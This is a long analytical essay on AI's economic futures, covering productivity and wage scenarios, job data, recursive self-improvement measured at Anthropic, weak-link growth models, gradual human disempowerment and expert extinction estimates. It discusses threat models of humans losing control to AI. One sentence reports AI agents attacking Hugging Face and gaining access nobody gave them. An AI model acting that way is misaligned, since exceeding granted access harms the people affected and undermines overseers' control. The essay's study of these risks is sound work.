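The same formula can also produce larger estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied it using their own reading of the evidence and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same approach but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Cunningham, it estimates that 40 percent of GDP is exposed and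 that AI will add 1.5 percent to GDP by 2035. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work was 60 percent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 percent.

The table compares some of these calculations with two of the 2030 scenarios in the paper by Korinek and colleagues. The scenarios' gains are in logarithms, so 0.45 means productivity on a task rises by 57 percent, and 0.80 means it more than doubles.

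| Calculation | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those it does | Gain where used | Labour's share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, "substantial" | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 15.5% |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% of the economy | All | 30% | Already included | 18% |

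Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how widely people will use AI. Software that reads medical scans well still needs regulatory approval, and hospitals need to know who pays if it misses a tumour. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that people used it in about one in ten of the cases where it could help, which implies that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of all work. Their extreme scenario requires that share to reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, about a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

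The multiplication becomes unreliable when the changes are large. Suppose a firm has two workers, one who bakes cakes and one who ices them. If a machine takes over the baking for free, half the firm's costs fall by 100 percent, so the multiplication gives a gain of 50 percent. The actual gain is 100 percent if the baker can learn icing, because both workers then ice and the firm sells twice as many cakes. If the baker can't learn, output doesn't rise. Korinek and colleagues use the multiplication only to explain their results, which come from solving the full model. In the extreme scenario, the full model gives a productivity gain of 13.4 percent, compared with 15.5 percent from the multiplication.

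The formula also leaves out any effect of AI other than making existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it. One is by creating new products, and another is by speeding up research, which some economists think could make growth explosive. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 0.71 percent as a ceiling on what AI can do, but it doesn't show that Acemoglu is wrong about cost savings over the next ten years.

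### How low could wages fall?

A large gain in productivity could go to workers or to the owners of machines. Suppose AI can do an hour of a translator's work, equally well, for $2 of computing. Employers then have no reason to pay a translator much more than $2 an hour, so translators must accept that or find other work. If AI can do every other kind of work just as cheaply, no other job will pay them better, and all wages fall towards the cost of computing.

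The usual reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $100 worth of drug research or $20 worth of translation, and researchers want all the available computing. Renting it would then cost about $100 an hour, so nobody would use it for translation. A human translator could still charge $20 for the same work, even though a machine could do it equally well.

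This works only while computing is scarce. If suppliers can add as much as anyone wants at $2 an hour, they will eventually build enough for both research and translation, and the translator's pay will fall back to $2. Korinek and colleagues say that computing capacity takes only a year or two to build, so a shortage may not protect wages for long, although a lack of electricity could prolong it. Comparative advantage means that people could always find something useful to do, but the work might not pay enough to cover rent.

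Korinek and Suh (2024) model these possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the tasks people can.) They rank tasks by how much computing it takes to automate them, and assume that machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. In the model, the long-run effect on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks can get.

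In the business-as-usual scenario, the difficulty of human work has no upper limit. However far automation advances, harder tasks remain for people, and output grows at about 2 percent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, there is a limit, and machines reach it within 20 years. Economic growth rises to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent, according to Cunningham's summary. In an aggressive scenario, machines reach the limit in five years. Everyone stays employed in this model, so all of the harm to workers appears as lower pay.

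Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a total for ten years, while Korinek's 18 percent is a yearly growth rate. When both are expressed per year, Korinek's figure is about 250 times Acemoglu's, rather than the 25 times Shenk describes.

Wages could also fall before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a little automation raises wages because it makes the economy more productive. If the amount of capital stays the same, a lot of automation lowers wages because too many workers compete for the tasks that are left. New factories, offices and equipment raise the value of the remaining tasks, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh add that a society could keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, even if machines could do them.

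The premise that human work has an upper limit of difficulty is easier to defend than the dates. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, argues for it on the grounds that the brain performs computation. If so, a large enough computer could in principle do the same work. This doesn't show that 20 years is enough, and Korinek himself gave business as usual a probability above 10 percent. The argument also doesn't apply to work that people value because a human does it.

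### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Amodei's company, Korinek and colleagues work out how three speeds of AI progress would affect the American economy by the start of 2030. They class the 62 percent of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive workers, and assume that AI takes over tasks only in those jobs. People who lose those jobs need time to find others, often in a different occupation. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

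| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
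| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, electricians do very well because the economy is a third larger, there is still wiring to do, and few former software engineers have become electricians. That result depends on leaving out robots, and Korinek and colleagues give this omission as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

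Whether cognitive workers lose mostly pay or mostly jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages could fall freely, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, unemployment in the group would reach 24 percent. AI could therefore harm workers even if unemployment stayed low.

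The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres and buildings. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 30 percent higher than without AI if capital is available without limit at the usual return, but 9 percent lower if the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume. Plentiful capital helps wages here because workers in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios still have many tasks that machines can't do, and cheap capital makes those tasks more valuable. Once machines can do everything, cheap capital only makes it cheaper to replace workers, which is why scarce computing kept wages up in the translator's case.

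To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it, then ran the answers through the model to estimate GDP. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. This estimate depends on the model as well as on the respondents' beliefs.

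### The Citrini memo

A much darker scenario had already unsettled investors that February. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Citrini Research and Alap Shah of Lotus Technology Management, is a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak, while productivity is growing faster than at any time since the 1950s.

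Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, by the investment strategist Sonu Varghese, summarises how this happens. AI agents find people the cheapest insurance, food delivery and financial advice, which destroys middlemen's profits. Firms replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The displaced workers crowd into service jobs and gig work, which pushes down wages, and they cut their spending. The top fifth of earners account for about 65 percent of American consumer spending, so their losses hurt other businesses and endanger the mortgage market. The memo uses the term "ghost GDP" for the resulting output, which appears in the national accounts but never reaches most households.

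Shares in many of the companies named in the memo fell on 23 February 2026, as did software shares more broadly. The fall shows that investors took the risk seriously for a day, but it is weak evidence that the scenario will happen. Citrini itself described the scenario as unlikely but worth thinking about.

Varghese's main objection is that the memo's numbers are inconsistent. It combines falling prices and a recession with total spending that grows by 5 to 10 percent a year. If prices are falling, real output must be growing even faster than spending, which is not a recession. He also objects that corporate profits are less than a tenth of national income, so if income grows by 8 percent and the whole increase goes to companies rather than workers, profits must rise by more than 80 percent, which would make a collapse in share prices unlikely.

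He is less convincing when he argues that companies have never kept all the gains from higher productivity. He himself reports that almost all of the productivity growth in the first three quarters of 2025 went into profit margins, although he warns that such short-run data are unreliable. And in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, output rises by a third while workers' total income barely changes. So even if the memo's accounting is wrong, workers could still get little of the growth.

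Varghese also thinks the memo underestimates governments. With unemployment at 10 percent and prices falling, he would expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates to zero and Congress to send people money, which they would spend. This is a good reason to doubt that the spiral would continue unchecked, but relief payments would not make it profitable to hire people for work that AI does more cheaply. Varghese himself sees a risk that companies will use AI instead of rehiring after an ordinary recession.

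### What has happened to jobs so far

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Lichtenberg recounts how Amodei's emphasis has changed several times since. In January 2026 he described AI as a general substitute for human labour that might create a lasting underclass. By May he was arguing, more hopefully, that people would concentrate on the last 10 percent of each job, but in June he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

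His company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also found that unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among workers in less exposed jobs. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

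McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's list in which Claude handled every task, and people with more expertise got better results from it. This explains why few occupations have disappeared, but employers can need fewer people without automating every task in a job. If AI does half the work of ten paralegals and the amount of legal work stays the same, five could do the rest.

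The evidence is more worrying for young workers. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for many American employers. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline. The economists allowed for shocks to particular firms, but they could not rule out every other reason employers might have cut back on junior staff.

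These findings are compatible with McCrory's. Young people entering a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their troubles might hardly change the national unemployment rate. Official statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or lawyer. Other results are mixed. According to Cunningham, the Penn Wharton Budget Model found that employment in jobs that AI could fully automate had fallen by only 0.75 percent since 2021, though growth had slowed in highly exposed occupations. Korinek and colleagues also describe the evidence on starting wages as mixed.

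The five years in Amodei's warning run until May 2030, so it is too early for Lichtenberg's headline to present McCrory as explaining why Amodei "was wrong". In September 2026 McCrory was one of the economists behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which barely differ before 2028. In the extreme scenario, unemployment ends at 11.9 percent, inside Amodei's range. Today's figures count strongly against the claim that AI is already a general substitute for labour, but they are little guide to 2030.

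### Abundance, and who would own it

Boosters argue that AI could speed up science and economic growth as well as make office work cheaper. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He imagined millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel laureate, designing experiments and directing people and robots to carry them out. He also hoped for very fast economic growth in poor countries.

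Altman made a similar case in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025, with more emphasis on cost. He expected AI and robots to help build more data centres and robots, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity it runs on. Part of the price of most things people buy pays for the work of designing, making and delivering them. If machines did all that work, many goods would cost little more than their materials and energy. Altman accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought the world would become rich enough to consider policies it couldn't afford before.

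Some things would stay scarce however much AI we had. Machines can't make more land in the centre of London, and people whose wages had fallen would be bidding for it against the owners of the machines. Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources that can't be reproduced may make the fall in wages worse. But a cure for cancer would be worth a great deal even to someone whose pay never rose, and GDP figures leave out much of that benefit.

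In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. An economy that would have produced $100 without AI produces about $132. Workers as a group get about $60 either way, and the owners of capital get about $72 instead of $40. These figures already account for price changes, so cheaper goods would not add to the workers' share.

The economy would produce enough to compensate the people who lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. No country has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology, and most American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports did not get full compensation.

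Compensating workers would be harder to afford if AI replaced many of them but was only slightly cheaper than they were. Korinek and colleagues test a case where AI's reach and productivity gains match those in the substantial scenario, but automation is as disruptive as in the extreme one and capital is hard to add. GDP ends up 7.2 percent higher, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain. Mediocre AI could therefore leave less to share than very powerful AI, even though it sounds safer.

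Amodei has called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Varghese suggests that the US government could buy stakes in AI companies and pass on the profits, as it has already bought into companies such as Intel. These measures all depend on a government being able to tax or own the businesses making the money. A country whose office workers lost their jobs to AI systems owned abroad might get cheaper services but very little revenue.

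## Why do so many scenarios end at an extreme?

In 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas plotted American income per head from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 along four lines. Their chart, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, includes near-normal growth, limitless wealth and human extinction. The table describes each line, with percentages calculated by compounding their growth rates.

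| Line | What it assumes | Income per head in 2050, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | AI is one more technology that keeps growth at 1.9 percent a year | +63% |
| AI boost | Growth is 0.3 percentage points higher for ten years | +68% |
| Benign singularity | Ever smarter machines learn to produce everything, and scarcity ends | No limit |
| Extinction | Machines overtake human intelligence, become malevolent and end humanity | Zero |

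Wynne and Derr considered the AI boost the more reasonable scenario. They wrote that little empirical evidence supported putting much weight on either extreme, and they called the line for the benign singularity hypothetical.

The chart attracted attention anyway. In *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill remarked that central banks rarely model the economic impact of human extinction. The political scientist Sean Richey objected that no model, regression or spreadsheet lay behind either extreme line. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, he called them "stories with axes" and argued that a central bank should discipline such stories instead of lending them its credibility. He is right that the two lines are only drawings, but Wynne and Derr didn't present them as anything more.

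A better complaint is that the chart leaves out most of the middle. Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, which had a median of 1.5 points and a top figure of 3.0. The median would put income per head in 2050 about 16 percent above the historical trend, and the top figure would put it about 34 percent above. The chart shows neither of these futures, nor anything else between a gain of a few percent and infinity.

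In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) drew a similar chart for the world economy using published studies. Their chart has two lines between modest growth and an intelligence explosion, but it still runs from explosion to extinction. They explain the spread mainly by what each study assumes about the technology. AI researchers expect AGI, while most economists do not. The low estimates are also based only on what recent models such as GPT-4 could do.

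### The premise that both extremes share

Both extreme lines on the Dallas chart start from the same event, AI surpassing human intelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, likewise says that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous benefits in science and healthcare, but might also make humans more likely to lose control. Doomers and boosters can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still expect opposite results.

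The main scenarios differ first in whether AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, including research. If it doesn't, growth stays near its trend or rises somewhat, and people lose some jobs and find others. If it does, the outcome depends on whether people keep control of it. If they lose control, they may die out or survive without power, unless the AI happens to treat them well. If they keep control, it depends on ownership whether most people share in the abundance or a few owners take nearly all of it.

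Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work by some date, and that if it can, people have a three in four chance of keeping control. That person gives 15 percent to very capable AI under control, 5 percent to very capable AI out of control, and 80 percent to something milder. If a run of impressive new models then raises the 20 percent to 60, the three figures become 45, 15 and 40 percent. The probability of each extreme has tripled, although the person has learned nothing about whether people can control AI. This is one reason someone like Amodei can sound like a doomer and a booster in the same essay.

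A tree of yes-or-no questions also exaggerates because it has no branches for intermediate outcomes, such as AI learning to do 70 percent of human work, or people controlling some systems and not others. Anyone who argues that the real outcomes are extreme has to explain why the world wouldn't stop at one of these points. The most common explanation is that AI will speed up AI research.

### A small difference in feedback

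The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But each further improvement may be harder to find, and progress will speed up only if the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Suppose AI's capability first doubles in 12 months. If AI helps a great deal with research, each later doubling might take 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 9.6 months and the third about 7.7. If AI's help can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding improvements, each doubling might take 1.25 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. In either case, ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable.

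| Each doubling takes this many times as long as the last | Time for five doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 years | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 4.1 years | 4.6 months | 6.5 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 6.1 years | 2.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 1.25 | 8.2 years | 7.5 years | 33.3 years |

Someone starting work today might see all ten doublings before changing jobs in the top row, but retire before the tenth in the bottom row. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings would take 9.6 months in one and 15 months in the other, and the measures of capability are disputed.

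Doublings of capability could not keep getting faster at a constant ratio forever. If the first took a year and each later one took 0.8 times as long as the one before, capability would become infinite at the five-year mark. Something must slow the process first, such as a shortage of chips or a limit on how efficient a program can be. If the ratio were 0.8 for the first five doublings and 1.25 after that, ten doublings would take about 7.6 years. AI could therefore still change the world within a decade even if the feedback that sped up its progress ran out.

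### How strong is the real feedback?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists tried to measure the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent.

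Their model describes growth in the efficiency of the algorithms that companies use to train AI. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the amount of new improvement per year by more than 1 percent, growth accelerates. If the increase is exactly 1 percent, growth stays exponential, and if it is less, growth slows down. If *E* is the elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the last. The ratio of 0.8 in the worked example corresponds to an *E* of about 1.32, and the ratio of 1.25 to about 0.68.

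In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. AI could be different because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then help improve the algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this feedback by multiplying three numbers. If the product is greater than 1, acceleration sustains itself.

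The first number is the return to research, which is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. The estimate is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, for each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The third is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. It must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, for the product of the three numbers to exceed 1.

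Nobody has measured that last number well, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough guess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach 15 percent per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

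The fourfold figure comes from employees' estimates, and the economists think it is very likely too high. But they think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current gain. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam is more doubtful. He calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figures imply that less than twice its current strength would be enough.

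In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

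Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who pointed to the redactions and to Anthropic's spending on computing, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That spending could matter even if METR is right about training, because AIs that do research need computing power too.

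The pace of progress can also double once without continuing to rise. If the doubling time in the worked example fell from 12 months to 6 after the first doubling and then stayed there, ten doublings would take 5.5 years, nearly as fast as in the 0.8 case but without a runaway. More worryingly, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for an earlier model only a few months before. By the economists' formula, a doubling of research effort would meet the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. But METR got the 12-times figure from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

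Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which a real acceleration could still lead to an outcome between the extremes. The first is a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI learns to make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI can improve the other step too. The second is an acceleration confined to work a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and programming. AI might then solve famous problems in mathematics while hospitals and building sites changed slowly.

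Even a strong loop, in which each AI model helps build the next, would not determine who is in control. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, argues for separating the use of AI as an input to AI research from handing AI the direction of that research. Many doomers think the first leads quickly to the second, because people have less time to check each new model before it helps build the next. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, they see the start of a fully automated loop as the moment humanity's fate passes to machines.

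### Could the world stay in the middle?

Some philosophers think that any middle outcome is temporary, whatever happens to AI research in the next few years. In a 2009 paper, *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposed that unless scientific effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. He later used "technological maturity" to mean a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. If he is right, our present level of technology will not last. Humanity will either reach maturity or fail to, most obviously by going extinct.

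The argument depends on long periods of time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in each century that humanity permanently leaves its present middle state, for better or worse. The chance of still being in that state is 35 percent after 1,000 years and about 0.5 percent after 5,000. But the chance of leaving it within the next 25 years is less than 3 percent, and it could easily outlast everyone now alive.

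Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related case in his 2021 essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He asks when, if ever, our descendants or their machines will spread across the galaxy. Expecting this to begin within a century or so is clearly a wild view. But someone who thinks it will take 100,000 years still believes that we live in a tiny, very unusual fraction of the galaxy's billions of years, just before it fills with life from Earth. Someone who thinks it will never happen must believe that something will stop it, such as extinction, a physical barrier or a permanent choice to stay at home.

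In another essay that year, *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky applied the same thinking to economic growth. If the world economy grew 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 10^70 times its present size, which is more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. The trend line on the Dallas chart therefore has to bend at some point, even though it looks like the moderate forecast.

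Karnofsky's arithmetic is sound, but it allows thousands of years of ordinary growth before the limit. Growth could also slowly stop and leave people living much as they do now, which would hardly be extreme for them. His essays are a good answer to the assumption that the present is normal, but they give little reason to expect an extreme by 2050. That expectation depends on the feedback loop or something like it.

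### Slow adoption and weak links

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will stay between the two extremes for the next several decades. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that an invention takes time to have its full effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations then change how they work, with each stage moving at its own pace. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood wherever the work required.

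AI may spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that an American health-software company sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it, it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators demand more evidence before they trust the next tool. Slow adoption fits the estimate by Korinek and colleagues that AI was still involved in very little American work in mid-2026.

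Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has to change the world. People decide how much power to hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of setting tasks for AI and supervising it, much as a crane operator directs a machine far stronger than any person. If so, very capable AI doesn't have to lead to either extreme.

The best reply is that an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt its models. It can use them in its own research as soon as they are ready, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to weaken the feedback loop that METR studied. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that progress inside the company will eventually depend on what systems learn from use in the world, as it did for self-driving cars. That seems likely for medicine but much less likely for writing better training code. As for power, the agents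 that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had given them.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti offer a different reason to expect a long intermediate period. They use the task model, but assume that production is only as strong as its weakest links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they find that in American industry the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of past economic growth to automation. But the tasks that people still do limit total production. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, and Jones reckons that an infinite amount of it would make the country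 only about 2 percent richer.

Suppose, for example, that developing a drug takes 100 days and AI can do some of the steps instantly.

| Share of the steps AI does instantly | Days the project takes | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

AI that does half the work only doubles the pace. Most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated, which is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth can't speed up greatly until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. The 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so anyone who believes full automation is possible will find it hard to avoid predicting explosive growth. A long period of partial automation would require some tasks to be easy to automate and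 others to need many orders of magnitude more computing.

Much of the disagreement between economists and technologists is about that last one or ten percent. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) uses as an example an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones has also considered a much faster case, in which everything improves at the pace of computer chips and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even that too slow and predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come earlier. We can learn from past data that weak links mattered when machines could do only some tasks, but not how long a task will stay difficult for future machines.

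Erik Brynjolfsson thinks both sides are partly right. He told Thornhill that the biggest gains from technologies such as steam and electricity often came from complementary investments, such as factories rebuilt around the electric motor. Growth could therefore disappoint for a long time before a large rise, so slow growth in the early years would not prove that a moderate outcome will last.

Weak links may also make the harms arrive sooner. Jones points out that when everything depends on the weakest link, breaking one link does a lot of damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI is good enough at everything else to make people rich. If he is right, the bottlenecks that delay the benefits boosters predict do not delay some of the harms doomers fear.

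### Losing control without a takeover

In the tree, people either keep or lose control when very capable AI arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could keep control at first and then lose it slowly through the labour market. This could happen without instrumental convergence, a secret plan or even a badly misaligned system.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a selfish ruler therefore has reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and replaces the soldiers, and its owners pay most of the tax, institutions have less reason to serve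 people.

Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop replacing people with AI. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one whose AI decides faster, and a state that protects human jobs may fall behind a rival that doesn't. As people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in others. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, while AI systems produce more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. Eventually people might be unable to change course even if nearly all of them wanted to. Output per head could rise the whole time, so on the Dallas chart this future might look like the benign singularity for many years.

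Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. A government with oil money depends less on taxing its citizens, and many such governments give them little political say. Norway is an exception because it was a strong democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and run the oil industry, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens' work.

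People who stop working would not lose their votes or their property. Pensioners have both and are politically powerful in most rich democracies. AI systems that faithfully served ordinary citizens could also help them notice what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because laws protect votes and property only as long as those who enforce the laws choose to. The comparison with pensioners is also imperfect, since pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work.

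The process would probably need much more automation than economists expect soon. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, American workers still receive 45 percent of national income in 2030, and a government would still have to tax them and keep their support. Voters could then pass laws on who owns AI companies and which decisions only a human may make, but they would have to do so while their labour still gave them bargaining power.

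## How likely do experts, forecasters and the public think the extremes are?

Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade caused alarm in September 2026, but AI researchers had been giving similar estimates for years, usually without a deadline. That same month, the research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, in which about half of respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 percent or more. Other groups' answers range from well under 1 percent to about 50 percent, partly because they disagree and partly because pollsters ask them about different events.

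### AI researchers

Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and defends its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

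The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Across all three versions, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The writer Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less, while the most worried quarter gave 25 percent or more. He asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers when the field can't agree on anything. The answers don't amount to a consensus on 10 percent, but they do show that concern extends well beyond a few activists.

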